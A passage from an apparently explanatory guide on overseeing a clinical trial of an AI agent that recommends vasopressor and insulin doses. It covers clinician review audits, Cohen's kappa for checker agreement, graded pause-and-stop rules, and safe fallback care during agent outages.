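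Time per review is mainly useful for identifying reviews that were too short. Clinicians may get faster with practice and still check just as well, but one who approves a recommendation in four seconds cannot have read the chart unless they already had it open. The team should look at the share of very short reviews, especially at night and for recommendations that differ from the clinician's own plan, which need the most thought.

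Disagreement between checkers can show whether vetoes follow any common standard. The team can send a random 5% of recommendations to a second clinician who doesn't know what the first decided. The patient's treatment should not wait for this, but if the second clinician sees a danger, they should call the ward. Raw agreement is misleading when vetoes are uncommon. Two clinicians who each vetoed 10% of recommendations at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

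kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If the two clinicians agree on 90% of recommendations and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is only moderate. The clinicians probably need a clearer definition of danger. Rising agreement is not always a good sign, because it can also happen when both clinicians start approving everything.

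### Graded responses

The team should agree in advance on steps short of ending the trial, because people will hesitate to act if ending it is their only option. The triggers below are examples, and each team would have to set its own from its silent run.

| Response | Possible trigger | Who can order it | What is needed to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a case | A near miss, or an unexplained injury | Any member of staff | Nothing, since the trial continues |
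| Pause at one site | A fault in the data feed, or clinicians miss half of the dangerous test cases | The senior clinician on duty | A repair or retraining, and agreement from the trial's safety lead |
| Return to shadow mode | An unexplained shift in recommendations, or too many dangerous ones | The safety lead or the monitoring board | A new silent run that meets the original criteria, and the board's agreement |
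| Full stop | The stopping rule is met, or more patients die with the agent | The sponsor, on the board's advice | A new protocol and new permission |

Any clinician or nurse should also be able to switch the agent off for a single patient immediately, without asking anyone. Stopping should need less authority than restarting, because pausing a site by mistake delays recruitment by a few days, whereas the fault may recur if a site resumes before anyone has found it. The protocol should require the sponsor to tell the ethics committee if it rejects the board's advice to stop, because the sponsor may have money or reputation at stake. Regulators and ethics committees can also halt a trial.

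A team may be tempted to loosen a stopping rule once it has been met. In the trial of palbociclib and ganitumab for a rare bone cancer, side effects triggered the original stopping rule, and the researchers had to amend the protocol and continued under a new one. This can be legitimate, for instance if the rule counted events that turned out to be mild. But because the team wants the trial to continue, the board should approve the new rule, and the report should give the results under both rules.

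### Care when the agent is off

Patients still need treatment while the agent is off, so the protocol has to specify who decides on it. In the Oralytics trial, the software prepared a schedule of messages for the next 70 days every morning, so that a participant's phone could keep using the last schedule it had received if the service failed. If the software could not build a schedule, it decided on each message at random, with even odds. If new data were faulty, the agent did not learn from them. Trella and colleagues used all three backups during the trial. The whole service was down on four days, affecting 23 or 24 participants each time, and their phones used the stored schedules.

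For vasopressors or insulin, the safest fallback is ordinary care, starting from the clinician's recorded plan if it is recent, as with an expired recommendation. A stored schedule would be unacceptable because a dose that the agent chose yesterday may be dangerous today, and a coin toss would be unacceptable too. The need for this fallback is another reason to have clinicians record a plan every time, which keeps them in practice at deciding for themselves.

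In Qin and colleagues' simulator, a critically low oxygen level makes the software choose a conservative treatment and call an expert. The expert is needed because a patient in that condition may need more treatment immediately, so a fixed "conservative" treatment is not a safe substitute.

Switching off the agent must not interrupt treatment that has already begun. If the agent recommended vasopressin at noon and its server fails at two, the infusion should continue until a clinician decides otherwise, because stopping it suddenly could make the patient's blood pressure collapse. Long-acting insulin given in the morning will still be lowering glucose in the evening, so staff need to see every dose the patient has had on the agent's advice. The hospital should keep a record of these doses and the patient's latest readings somewhere that does not depend on the agent's server.

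When the agent is off, the display should show this and name the clinician responsible for the next decision. That clinician needs enough time for the work. If a ward has reduced its specialist cover because the agent did part of the work, a failure at night would leave patients with worse care than before the trial. The team should rehearse a shutdown at each site before the first patient enrols, including one at three in the morning.

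The intention-to-treat analysis includes patients whose agent was off for part of their stay. The team should log when each outage starts and ends and what treatment patients receive during it. If outages are common, the trial will measure the effect of an unreliable agent, and server faults could hide either a benefit or a harm.
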